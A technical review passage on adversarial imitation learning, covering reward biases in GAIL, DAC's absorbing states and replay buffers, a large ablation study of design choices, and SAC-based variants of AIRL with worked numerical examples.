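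*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) shows that a better discriminator would not help. It assumes an ideal discriminator that gives the same positive reward to every expert action and zero to any other. Following the expert almost to the goal and then looping forever still earns a higher return than finishing whenever the discount factor γ exceeds 0.618, however long the path is. In practice, γ is usually close to 1.

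The reward log D has the opposite problem. It is always negative, so an agent can score better by ending the episode early. Suppose a walking robot imitates the expert so well that D is 1/2 at every step. It receives −0.69 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of −69 over an unlimited walk with γ = 0.99. If it instead ends the episode at once by throwing itself to the ground, and D for that action is 0.01, its total is only −4.6.

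AIRL uses the log-odds reward, log D − log(1 − D). This reward is zero once the learner matches the expert, but early in training the discriminator easily recognizes an unskilled learner, so most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly learn to end the episode early to avoid the penalties, without imitating the expert.

These biases can be mistaken for learning from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5 for every input and used −log(1 − D) as the reward to train an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Without seeing any demonstrations, the agent reached a return of around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's and better than behaviour cloning. It received a reward of 0.69 for every step it stayed upright, and staying upright is a large part of hopping. A good GAIL score on a task like this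 is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything about the expert.

### A learned reward for having finished

DAC learns a reward for what follows the end of an episode, instead of leaving it implicitly at zero. It adds an absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. Each state description gets one extra number, which is 0 during the episode and 1 in the absorbing state, where all the other numbers are 0. When an expert or learner trajectory reaches a terminal state, DAC redirects its last transition to the absorbing state and adds one transition from the absorbing state to itself. This lets the discriminator score how expert-like it is to end the episode.

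If the absorbing state has reward r_abs, the return from the last real step becomes

R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r_abs + γ² r_abs + ⋯ = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r_abs / (1 − γ)

Kostrikov and colleagues had the Q-functions learn the value from the stored transitions, because they found that putting the closed form on the right directly into the training targets was much less stable.

In the three-state example, the expert's trajectory now has three transitions and the learner's has five. The best discriminator gives D = 0.45 for going from state 1 to state 2, and 0.625 for both the step to the goal and the absorbing state. Under −log(1 − D), the rewards are 0.61, 0.98 and 0.98. The expert's route has a return of 97.7, compared with 96.4 for the detour and 30.5 for endless looping, so delaying the goal no longer increases the return.

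But the expert collects about 96 of its 97.7 after the episode ends. If the task could also end in failure, and failure led to the same absorbing state, an agent that failed on its first move would still collect 97.1. Jena and colleagues raise the general objection that DAC has one absorbing state for every kind of ending. The log-odds reward, which DAC's published pseudocode uses, at least penalizes the wrong move itself.

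Jena and colleagues tested the objection on small grid worlds, with 1,000 expert episodes of about ten steps each. They trained their version of DAC on-policy with PPO, so their experiment tests the absorbing state without the replay buffer. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. GoToDoor ends when the agent opens any of four doors, but only the red one counts as a success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode either way. In DistShift, the agent can also end the episode by falling into lava. The table gives success rates over three seeds with 20 test episodes each.

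| Method | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GAIL, log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| GAIL, log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |
| On-policy DAC | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |

DAC's 26% in GoToDoor is about what an agent would get by opening a door at random. The log-odds reward did best without any absorbing state, and Jena and colleagues recommend it as a simple fix. None of these five tasks gives a bonus for survival, so the result doesn't refute the warning about early finishing, which concerned tasks that do. A designer who knows that a task has several endings could give each its own absorbing state, but DAC was meant to make that kind of task knowledge unnecessary.

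*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that DAC turns a finite task into an infinite one and needs extra software around the environment to add the terminal states. Jena and colleagues point out that this may be impossible when the environment is a fixed interface.

### Training the discriminator on old data

AIRL's discriminator already trained on samples from the last 20 iterations of the policy. DAC goes further and draws the learner's samples from the whole replay buffer R. The objective is

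max over D: E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_R[log(1 − D(s,a))]

To recover GAIL's objective, one would have to weight each sample by how much more often the current policy produces it than the buffer does:

max over D: E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_R[(p_π(s,a) / p_R(s,a)) · log(1 − D(s,a))]

The ratio p_π/p_R is an importance weight. Kostrikov and colleagues left it out because the two densities are hard to estimate and the weights could make the discriminator's updates very noisy. One could instead multiply the ratios of action probabilities along a trajectory, but Kang notes that the variance of such products grows exponentially with the horizon. The original paper's only evidence that the correction can be omitted is that DAC worked well without it.

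Without the weight, training pushes the buffer as a whole, rather than the current policy alone, towards the expert's behaviour. In the courier example, the expert goes north 71% of the time. Suppose half of the buffer comes from an old policy that went north 50% of the time, and half from the current policy, which goes north 71% of the time. North then makes up 60.5% of the moves in the buffer, and the best discriminator gives D = 0.54 for north and 0.42 for south. The current policy already matches the expert, but the reward still pushes it to go north more often. The buffer would match the expert only if the current policy went north 92% of the time. If the old data made up a tenth of the buffer, that figure would be 73%, so the error shrinks as the share of old data falls.

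*Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019), which introduced an alternative called ValueDICE, makes the same criticism, that the discriminator measures a divergence between the expert and the replay buffer. In *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024), Chang, Huang and colleagues call this a fundamental problem of DAC, because imitation isn't guaranteed to succeed when the buffer is far from the current policy. However, a later proof shows that the uncorrected objective can converge under certain assumptions.

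Chang and colleagues' remedy, AILBoost, trains the mixture of policies that produced the data. Each new policy enters with weight α, and the weights of all earlier policies are multiplied by 1 − α. The discriminator trains on the buffer with these weights, and SAC finds the next policy. At the start of each episode, the final agent picks one of the stored policies, using the weights as probabilities, and follows it to the end. The discriminator therefore compares the expert with the same mixture that runs at test time.

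On five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies, AILBoost beat DAC in aggregate over three seeds and matched the expert from a single trajectory. The gap was widest on the hardest task, making a humanoid stand. On two tasks with camera images, AILBoost matched DAC or did somewhat better. AILBoost also uses a different discriminator loss, so the weights may not account for all of the improvement.

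DAC trains the policy with TD3. The buffer stores transitions without fixed rewards, and DAC computes the reward with the latest discriminator each time it draws a transition. Otherwise the Q-functions would learn from outdated rewards. A gradient penalty discourages steep changes in the discriminator's output, which limits overfitting to the few demonstrations.

### The experiments and the factor of 10

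The main tests copied Ho and Ermon's set-up on MuJoCo tasks, using four demonstrations and keeping only every twentieth time step. The baselines were behaviour cloning and the original TRPO implementation of GAIL, plus a PPO version of GAIL on one task. Kostrikov and colleagues ran ten seeds and evaluated each over ten episodes. DAC reached returns comparable to GAIL's with far fewer environment steps, and within the first million steps it outperformed GAIL on every task.

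A second set of tests used a simulated Kuka robot arm and human demonstrations recorded with a virtual-reality headset and a hand controller. The arm had to reach one of three blocks as fast as possible, or push one block next to another. With 600 full demonstrations, the reward −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely. DAC learned quickly from the same sort of noisy data. Kostrikov and colleagues also trained AIRL's discriminator within the DAC framework, with and without a learned absorbing reward, to show that AIRL needs the correction too. They present these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

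Kostrikov and colleagues report an average 10-fold reduction in environment steps in the abstract, but claim a reduction "by many orders of magnitude" in the introduction. Only the smaller claim is credible. If DAC needs about a million steps where GAIL needs 10 million with PPO or 25 million with TRPO, the factor is between 10 and 25. Even two orders of magnitude would mean cutting 25 million steps to 250,000. The paper doesn't list step counts by task, so a reader can't recompute the average.

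The comparison also changes several things at once. Jena and colleagues call it unfair to compare an off-policy method with on-policy ones. Much of the gain could come from TD3 alone, which also needs less data than TRPO in ordinary reinforcement learning. The absorbing state probably contributes little to the saving. In Jena and colleagues' on-policy runs, adding it made learning slower than with plain GAIL, perhaps because the agent had one more reward to learn. A later study of 500,000 trained agents retested many of these design choices.

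DAC reduces environment steps but not demonstrations or computation. It used the same four demonstrations as GAIL, and it does more computation per step. After an episode of 1,000 steps, it updates the discriminator 1,000 times and then the policy 1,000 times. It therefore makes about a million updates of each in a million steps, while GAIL makes 500 policy updates in 25 million steps. These counts exaggerate the difference in computation, because each GAIL update covers 50,000 steps and DAC's updates use small batches. Even so, a team with a fast simulator and few processors could reasonably prefer GAIL.

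### What DAC recovers

DAC recovers a policy, using a training signal from the discriminator that changes whenever the learner or the buffer does. At the discriminator's optimum, the log-odds reward equals log(ρ_E/ρ_R), where ρ_E and ρ_R are the expert's and the buffer's occupancies. This reward is zero everywhere if the buffer comes to match the expert. If the buffer never fully matches, as in the courier's half-old buffer, the remaining signal reflects the learner's past mistakes. The absorbing reward depends on the buffer in the same way, so it doesn't estimate how much the expert values finishing.

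DAC's standard discriminator does not separate a reward from potential-based shaping, which AIRL attempts to do with a reward term g and a shaping term h. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) concludes that GAIL and DAC recover only the expert's policy and "will fail miserably in dynamic environments". DAC can learn g if it uses AIRL's discriminator instead of GAIL's, but g can be trusted only under the same conditions as in AIRL.

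### Stability since 2025

Needing fewer steps is of limited use if training is erratic, and a reward that keeps changing is hard to learn from. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) studied this problem in Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a relative of GAIL for lifelike movement. When the experimenters stopped updating the policy but kept training the discriminator, its rewards still varied widely. They attribute this to regions covered by neither the expert's data nor the learner's, where the discriminator's output is arbitrary. A policy update can move the agent into such a region.

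Old data can help the discriminator, despite the mismatch it causes. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial imitation to language models, keeps replay buffers for the discriminator to stabilize training, because they broaden the data it trains on. The method also updates the discriminator several times per policy update and clips extreme rewards. Chang and colleagues had similarly found with AILBoost that too few discriminator updates generally hurt performance, while too many updates of either network wasted environment steps.

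The reward formula is also still unsettled. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) argues that the standard formulas come from divergence theory and neglect practical stability. It proposes an automatic search for a better one, scoring each candidate by how closely the trained policy's behaviour matches the expert's.

Sen and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, remove the separate discriminator. They fix the reward at 0 for expert pairs and −log 2 for all others, and use these values in the training targets of two Q-functions like TD3's. On BipedalWalker, a two-legged walking task, the agent reached the expert's level within 200,000 steps, while GAIL levelled off below it. The result covers only one task and used 100 expert trajectories, compared with DAC's four, and the returns still varied a lot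 during training.

Off-policy learning does not always work better. Lessa, Boukheddimi and Kirchner (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk and trot like a dog, using AMP with either SAC or PPO. SAC earned higher imitation rewards but took longer to learn a good policy, and its buffers needed more computing resources. The run with two gaits used about 6 billion steps in 40 hours, spread over 4,096 parallel simulations. At that speed, saving steps matters less. The imitation rewards are also hard to compare, since each method trains its own discriminator and a more lenient one gives higher rewards. Nor did the robot learn from imitation alone, since a separate reward for walking forwards made up 40% of the total. Lessa and colleagues plan to favour recent data when sampling the buffer, so that the samples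 better reflect the current policy.

Better initialization can also save steps. Ho and Ermon suggested initializing GAIL's policy with behaviour cloning, but later experiments found that most of the benefit disappears early in training. In *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that the reward still starts out random, and training on it soon spoils the cloned policy. Their method, CoPT-AIL, also initializes the reward, using log π_BC(a|s), where π_BC is the cloned policy. This estimates log π_E, the shaped reward that made AIRL's state-action version useless for transfer. The shaping is harmless here because the reward only has to show which policy is better.

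Xu and colleagues tested this on eight DeepMind Control tasks with three seeds. Pretraining only the policy, by cloning, was about as fast as no pretraining and was unstable on two tasks. Initializing both was faster and more stable, and on four tasks it came close to expert performance with significantly fewer steps than earlier methods. The guarantee covers only problems with finitely many states and actions. It also includes a factor C, the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the cloned policy visits a state to how often the expert does. C becomes very large if the cloned policy drifts into states the expert almost never visits.

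Experiments now commonly allow a million environment steps. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses this limit for each method on four MuJoCo tasks, with a single expert trajectory, and still includes a variant of DAC among its baselines. Methods that learn a model of the environment need fewer steps. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) reports about 60,000 on Hopper, 120,000 on the two-legged Walker2d and 90,000 on the humanoid. OPT-AIL, a recent method that learns no such model, needed between 210,000 and 320,000 on the same tasks. However, those experiments used 64 expert trajectories, 16 times as many as DAC had.

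## A study of 500,000 trained agents: which design choices matter

DAC differed from GAIL in its learning algorithm, its use of old data and its treatment of episode endings, so it was unclear which change produced the tenfold reduction in samples. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) built a single program that let them vary more than 50 such choices independently, and used it to train over 500,000 agents.

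### How the study compared the choices

Five of the ten tasks used the MuJoCo robots HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. The other five used Adroit, a simulated five-fingered hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The door and hammer tasks each had two versions, one with demonstrations from a trained agent and one with demonstrations from a person. Every task had 11 demonstrations, and the experimenters kept one in every twenty state-action pairs.

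Orsini and colleagues drew every setting at random for each configuration, because design choices interact and changing one at a time can mislead. They first varied 57 settings and trained more than 120,000 agents. They then dropped the clearly poor options and trained more than 250,000 agents in a second sweep of 43 settings. Most of their conclusions are based on the second sweep.

The study tested each agent ten times during training, over 50 episodes each time, and averaged the ten results. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 1 means the expert's return. The average depends on how fast an agent learns as well as how well it performs at the end. An agent that matches the expert from the third test onwards scores at least 0.8, while one that matches it only at the tenth may score 0.1.

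To judge an option such as PPO, the study reported the 95th percentile of scores across all configurations that used it. This is roughly the best score a user could expect from trying 13 random configurations, because the chance that all 13 fall below it is 0.95¹³, or 51%. The measure therefore favours options that work under many settings over options that excel under only a few.

### What saved environment steps

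The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm mattered a great deal. PPO needed far more steps than the off-policy algorithms SAC, TD3 and D4PG, which predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. The three off-policy algorithms performed about equally. This is consistent with the suspicion that much of DAC's improvement in sample efficiency came simply from using TD3.

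Keeping old data also helped. In most environments it was best never to delete anything from the policy's replay buffer, and the discriminator did best when it drew the learner's samples from as large a buffer as possible. On these tasks, the benefit of more data outweighed any harm from leaving out the importance weights, as DAC does. This is much broader evidence for that shortcut than Kostrikov and colleagues had.

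Pretraining the policy by behaviour cloning is popular but had little lasting effect, because the value network and the reward both still started out random. Mixing expert transitions into the policy's training batches, also popular, gave very small gains, and on the humanoid even one expert transition for every 256 of the learner's significantly hurt performance. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the discriminator overfits to the demonstrations and gives expert transitions rewards that are too high.

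Observation normalization, which papers often treat as a detail, frequently changed the score more than the choice of reward formula or learning algorithm did. It rescales each input, such as a joint angle, to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Normalization helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and whether to compute the mean and deviation from the demonstrations or from the learner's own data also depended on the task. If two algorithms normalize differently, researchers comparing them could therefore attribute a difference in score to the wrong component.

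Regularization, which keeps the discriminator from overfitting, mattered less than earlier work suggested. DAC relies on a gradient penalty, and some researchers had concluded that off-policy methods need one. Orsini and colleagues got excellent results with no explicit regularizer on the four easiest tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant), though regularizers helped on harder ones. Spectral normalization, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input, did best overall, but dropout and weight decay, two standard tools of supervised learning, did about as well as the gradient penalty. An unregularized discriminator worked best with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, at least a hundred times lower than the best rate for the policy. Perhaps a discriminator that learns this slowly has little chance to memorize the demonstrations.

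### How much of the score was a survival bonus

In five of the tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, the humanoid and pen), episodes vary in length and longer ones tend to go with better behaviour. Without absorbing states, the reward −log(1 − D) did much better on these tasks than log D or the log-odds log D − log(1 − D). Adding DAC's absorbing states removed this advantage, which had apparently come much more from the bonus for staying upright than from imitating the expert.

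With absorbing states, the log-odds reward did best on every task that used demonstrations from trained agents. The reward log D did almost as well, and −log(1 − D) did worse on the humanoid and pen. Absorbing states had hurt performance in Jena and colleagues' grid worlds, where an episode could end in success or failure. On the robots, an early ending normally means a fall, so a single absorbing state is less likely to conflate the two outcomes.

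A fourth formula, FAIRL, did so badly in the first sweep that Orsini and colleagues left it out of the second. Its reward is −x·exp(x), where x is the discriminator's log-odds that its input came from the expert. At x = 3, a probability of about 95%, the reward is about −60. Clipping extreme rewards helped FAIRL considerably, which supports the researchers' guess that the exponential caused its poor performance.

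### AIRL's reward formula and AIRL's discriminator

Most of AIRL's design lies in its discriminator, so the good results of the log-odds formula, often called the "AIRL reward", are not enough to call AIRL a success. Orsini and colleagues tested the discriminator's design separately. They took an ordinary network and added AIRL's two modifications as options: the shaping term γh(s′) − h(s), and the subtraction of log π(a|s) from the discriminator's log-odds.

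The shaping term barely affected the scores. The log π term lowered them significantly, mainly because it worked badly with SAC. The term requires a policy that gives probabilities to actions, so the study could test it only with SAC and PPO. The result is evidence against combining this term with a replay buffer, but it is much weaker evidence about AIRL in its original, on-policy form.

Orsini and colleagues do not explain why the combination fails, but it may be because AIRL's discriminator, exp f / (exp f + π), assumes that the learner's samples come from the current policy π. An action from an old policy may be very unlikely under the current one. The discriminator's output is then close to 1, which labels the learner's action as the expert's, unless f becomes very negative.

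For the courier with the half-old buffer, this makes the best f −0.18 for north and −1.55 for south. The gap is about 1.4, but the expert's actual preference for north is only 0.9. If f were perfectly trained, the log π term would cancel and not affect the policy's reward. In practice, the network must relearn f whenever the policy changes, and it always lags behind.

Orsini and colleagues note that AIRL's modifications were meant to recover rewards that transfer. The study's scores measure imitation, so we cannot tell from them whether the shaping term achieves this. If the term only separates the reward from the shaping, we would expect it to leave imitation unchanged.

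### Why human demonstrations changed the ranking

On door and hammer, the study could compare human demonstrations with those of a trained agent while keeping the task the same. Several recommendations changed:

| Choice | Trained agent's demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward | log-odds | −log(1 − D) |
| Discriminator's input | better with actions | better without actions |
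| Regularization | less important | more important |
| Discriminator | larger network, higher learning rate | smaller network, lower learning rate |

People behave differently from trained policies. Someone who stops to think produces a run of idle steps before the action that matters, so idling is by far the most common action recorded in that state. A person's next action may also depend on what happened earlier, and a policy that sees only the current state cannot copy that dependence.

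Differences in episode length also made imitation harder. The human demonstrators stopped when they considered the task done, sometimes after more than 200 steps, while the learner's episodes always last exactly 200. A learner that matches a short demonstration still has steps left after opening the door, and one that copies a long demonstration must move faster than the person did. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is why ignoring the actions helped, since the learner has to make similar movements at a different speed.

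The same mismatch may explain the change of reward. In a state that the expert never visits, an ideal discriminator gives D = 0, so the log-odds reward is minus infinity, while −log(1 − D) is 0. If the learner cannot avoid such states, the log-odds penalty has no limit. The log-odds reward minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from learner to expert, which can be infinite, whereas −log(1 − D) minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds log 2. A survival bonus cannot explain the change here, because the learner cannot lengthen its episodes.

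Two tasks are weak evidence for a general rule about human data. Some of the hammer demonstrations also had low returns and may have been failures, and the true reward used for scoring differed slightly from what the people were trying to maximize. In the door task, for example, the reward is highest when the door is fully open, but a person might stop just before that point. Still, the comparison casts doubt on rankings based only on demonstrations from trained agents, which include most of the rankings in this field.

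### A recommendation that reversed

Two months after the study by Orsini and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) compared several methods in one code base, with the same tuning budget for each. The comparison used PPO. The paper's main advice was to consider non-adversarial methods. The best performer was generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL), which needs no trained discriminator. It uses a fixed similarity function to compare each of the learner's state-action pairs with the expert's pairs and with the learner's own. The reward is the average similarity to the expert's pairs minus the average similarity to the learner's.

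In 2023 they rebuilt every method on SAC and came to a different conclusion. Each method got 30 rounds of tuning for each number of demonstrations, a million environment steps and ten final seeds. This time the demonstrations were complete trajectories. The table gives returns after training on 5 and on 25 trajectories. AdRIL gives a positive reward to the expert's state-action pairs, zero to the learner's recent pairs and a negative reward to the learner's old pairs. PWIL bases its reward on how far the learner's steps are from the expert's.

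| Method (5 / 25 trajectories) | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 5,439 / 5,558 | 11,239 / 11,392 | 3,518 / 3,468 | 5,110 / 5,056 |
| PWIL | 3,168 / 5,040 | 10,776 / 10,786 | 3,530 / 3,418 | 3,679 / 3,855 |
| AdRIL | 1,192 / 5,246 | 37 / 11,244 | 3,584 / 3,580 | 169 / 4,963 |
| Behaviour cloning | 588 / 4,698 | 52 / 5,551 | 701 / 3,272 | 909 / 4,956 |
| GMMIL | 575 / −8 | 300 / 620 | 820 / 855 | 60 / 13 |

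GAIL did best on every task except Hopper, and training on five demonstration trajectories worked almost as well as training on 25. The version of GAIL tested is closer to DAC than to the 2016 method, since it learns off-policy, uses absorbing states and could be tuned to include other improvements developed over the years.

GMMIL and two other methods collapsed when Arulkumaran and Lillrank converted them from on-policy to off-policy learning, despite considerable effort and extra regularization. The on-policy originals had worked in an early version of their code, and they suspect a fundamental problem with the conversion. The 2021 advice therefore seems to have depended on PPO. When training is off-policy to save environment steps, the adversarial method benefits from old data, but some simpler methods stop working.

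As noted earlier, GAIL's advantage over behaviour cloning shrinks when demonstrations are complete, but how much it shrinks depends on the task and the number of demonstrations. With 25 full trajectories and no environment steps, cloning reached 98% of GAIL's return on Walker2d and 94% on Hopper, but only 49% on HalfCheetah. With five trajectories, it was far behind GAIL on every task. A team that can easily record a few dozen demonstrations should try cloning first, as Arulkumaran and Lillrank recommend.

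In Arulkumaran and Lillrank's failed runs, the learned reward rose during training even when the policy wasn't improving, so a rising reward did not indicate success. They could choose good settings, as could Orsini and colleagues, because their simulators supplied the true reward. Someone who uses imitation because no such reward exists can't tune this way, and may do worse than either study suggests.

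### Letting a language model search for the reward formula

In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues started an automatic search from the four formulas that Orsini and colleagues had compared. In each of ten generations, the language model GPT-4.1-mini received 20 pairs of formulas, written as code with their scores, and combined each pair into a new formula. The researchers trained agents with every new formula on a simplified version of Space Invaders and kept the ten best formulas.

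The search tested 200 candidates in three hours. Each test trained 16 agents for 10 million steps, or 32 billion steps in all, which is feasible only because the simulator runs on graphics processors. The winning formula was

r = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1)

where x is again the discriminator's log-odds. Since sigmoid(x) is just D, a little algebra turns this into D³ / (D² + (1 − D)²). It always lies between 0 and 1, and it falls much faster than GAIL's reward when behaviour looks unlike the expert's.

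| Log-odds x | D | GAIL's reward | Discovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.002 |

Chirra and colleagues associate log-odds near −2 with almost random behaviour. GAIL still gives such behaviour 18% of the reward it gives a perfect match, while the new formula gives less than 1%. They suggest that the lower reward makes the training signal less noisy. In support, they found that using either of the formula's two factors alone, which fall off more slowly, gave worse results.

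On Space Invaders, the new formula brought behaviour 20% closer to the expert's than GAIL did and raised the normalized return by 12.5%. It also outperformed all four hand-made formulas on two other simplified Atari games. On five simulated robots, its mean score was significantly higher than theirs. However, AIRL's log-odds reward had a slightly better median and scored higher on Reacher, a robot arm that reaches for a target.

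On the games, part of the new formula's lead over the log-odds reward may be a survival bonus, since episodes varied in length and the new formula is never negative. Chirra and colleagues think that the log-odds reward, which was mostly negative, taught agents to end the game early. A survival bonus cannot explain the new formula's lead over GAIL, whose reward is also never negative, but this lead depended on the regularizer. Across the three games, the new formula scored 0.85 against GAIL's 0.73 with a gradient penalty, but trailed GAIL by 0.80 to 0.85 with no regularizer and by 0.61 to 0.73 with an entropy bonus for the discriminator.

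Imitation with this formula still takes many environment steps. The robot experiments used PPO and ran 50 million steps per agent, twice the 25 million that Kostrikov and colleagues had set out to reduce. The only other algorithm tested, A2C, is also on-policy, so it is unknown whether the advantage would hold for a method that learns from a replay buffer. The formula also has no convergence guarantee, because it doesn't correspond to any of the standard divergences.

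Once the learner matches the expert, every step earns 0.25, and the reward carries no more information about the expert's aims than GAIL's does. Chirra and colleagues wanted better policies and did not try to infer rewards. Like Orsini and colleagues, and Arulkumaran and Lillrank, they judged the agents' behaviour. None of these researchers trained a new agent on a finished reward, although Fu and colleagues had done so with the disabled ant.

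## Soft actor-critic inside AIRL: faster imitation and a dispute over transfer

Fu and colleagues trained AIRL's policy with TRPO, an on-policy algorithm. In 2020, researchers began replacing TRPO with off-policy soft actor-critic (SAC) to save environment steps. This speeds up imitation, but researchers disagree about whether the learned reward still works in a changed environment. The theory offered to explain failures to transfer is much weaker than the experiments.

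### Replacing the optimizer

AIRL alternates between training the discriminator and improving the policy, and its pseudocode allows any policy optimizer. With SAC, improving the policy takes four steps:

1. Act with the current policy and add the transitions to the buffer.
2. Draw a batch of old transitions (s, a, s′) and compute their rewards r with the latest discriminator.
3. Draw a new action a′ from the current policy at s′, and move Q(s,a) towards r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′)].
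4. Move the policy towards one that chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α).

The designer can fix the temperature α or let the algorithm adjust it to hold the policy's entropy near a target.

### Three early versions

*Discriminator Soft Actor Critic without Extrinsic Rewards* (Nishio, Kuyoshi and colleagues, 2020) builds on soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), which gives a reward of 1 for every demonstrated transition and 0 for every transition of the learner's own. A learner far from the demonstrations therefore receives almost only zeros. The paper's method, DSAC, replaces these fixed rewards with AIRL's log-odds reward, log D − log(1 − D), but uses an ordinary discriminator without AIRL's formula. It was tested on four simulated robots with four expert trajectories, a million environment steps and ten seeds. DSAC outperformed SQIL on all four robots when DAC's absorbing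 state was added, but its performance dropped sharply on Hopper and Walker2D without it. On simple tasks DSAC could be slower than SQIL, because it has to learn its reward first.

Samin Yeasar Arnob's Off-Policy AIRL, described in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, puts AIRL's discriminator into DAC's training loop and trains the policy with SAC. Arnob compared four rewards for the policy, using either the full log-odds or only the reward term g, and making g depend on either the state or the state and action. Using only g, with g depending on the state, did best by a wide margin, but the comparison used one seed on one task. In the main tests, with ten seeds and 50 demonstrations, Off-Policy AIRL beat DAC on Hopper and Walker2d within a million steps and roughly matched it on HalfCheetah and Ant after two million.

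Its reward transferred less well. In the shifted maze, retrained agents reached the goal but with high variance between runs, and they failed on the disabled ant. Arnob suspects that the leg sizes in Fu and colleagues' ant favoured their method. Retraining also started from the policy learned in the old environment, which Arnob notes doesn't explore much, so the reward may not be the only cause of the poor results.

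Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021), in *OPIRL*, dealt with the buffer more carefully. Their method starts from the identity

KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) = E_π[log(ρ_R/ρ_E)] + KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_R)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and ρ_π, ρ_E and ρ_R are the occupancies of the learner, the expert and the buffer. A discriminator trained on the buffer can estimate the ratio in the first term. The second term penalizes the policy for straying from the buffer, which DAC leaves out. OPIRL replaces that term with an upper bound, then changes variables so that the whole objective can be computed from starting states and stored transitions. The practical version departs from the derivation: it drops log π and the shaping term from the reward, adds an entropy bonus like SAC's, and copies the expert's action wherever the Q-function rates it at least as highly as the learner's own.

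With one demonstration and a million steps, OPIRL scored 5,332 on the humanoid, compared with 5,225 for DAC and 187 for AIRL. For the transfer tests, Hoshino and colleagues trained the reward for only 500,000 steps, to avoid fitting it too closely to the current policy. The table gives average returns over five seeds.

| What was transferred | Shifted maze | Ant with doubled legs | Ant with shortened front legs |
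|---|---|---|---|
| OPIRL's reward | −14.4 | 2,024.1 | 621.9 |
| f-IRL's reward | −120.0 | 554.4 | 463.1 |
| AIRL's reward | −44.4 | −42.8 | −9.1 |
| DAC's policy | −32.1 | −4.1 | −39.4 |
| True reward | −8.4 | 5,419.4 | 729.9 |

Hoshino and colleagues call OPIRL's results on the ants "near-optimal", which is fair for the shortened legs, where it reached 85% of the score obtained with the true reward, but not for the doubled legs, where it reached 37% and varied enormously between runs. Still, an off-policy method did learn a reward that transferred. AIRL's scores here are a poor guide to what AIRL can do, because its on-policy learner fails even at plain imitation within a million steps. Hoshino and colleagues list too few interactions among the likely causes.

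### Counting the entropy bonus twice

DSAC, two of Arnob's four variants, and most later versions of SAC-AIRL train the policy on the log-odds reward. Nishio and colleagues point out that this reward returns to zero once imitation is complete. They treat this as a useful sign of progress, but it causes a problem with SAC.

AIRL's log-odds reward, f − log π, already contains an entropy bonus with temperature 1, and SAC adds its own. A calculation made for this report shows the effect at the courier's fork, where the expert goes north 71% of the time. Once the learner matches the expert, D is 1/2 and the reward is zero everywhere. SAC then maximizes only its entropy bonus, which pulls the learner away from the expert's policy and toward choosing each road half the time.

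The discriminator then pulls it back, and the learner settles in between. Let L be the logarithm of the learner's odds of going north, which is 0.9 for the expert. An optimal discriminator, trained on the current policy, favours north by 0.9 − L at the fork. It favours the northern delivery by the same amount one step later, because only a courier who went north can make it. With γ = 0.9, the total advantage of going north is 1.9 × (0.9 − L). SAC divides this by α to get the log-odds of its policy, so the learner stops moving when

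αL = 1.9 × (0.9 − L)

With α = 1, L is 0.59 and the learner goes north 64% of the time.

The remedy is to give SAC f alone and let its entropy bonus supply the missing −log π. At the fork, f favours north by 0.9 whatever the learner does, so the condition becomes

αL = 0.9 + 0.9 × (0.9 − L)

With α = 1, the solution is L = 0.9, which is exactly the expert's behaviour. The temperature has to match, though.

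| Reward given to SAC | α = 0.2 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log D − log(1 − D) | 69% north | 64% north | 61% north |
| f | 83% north | 71% north | 64% north |

At a temperature of 0.2, which Arnob used for several tasks, f makes the learner greedier than the expert. Multiplying f by the temperature α corrects this for any α. If the algorithm adjusts α during training, the multiplier has to change too.

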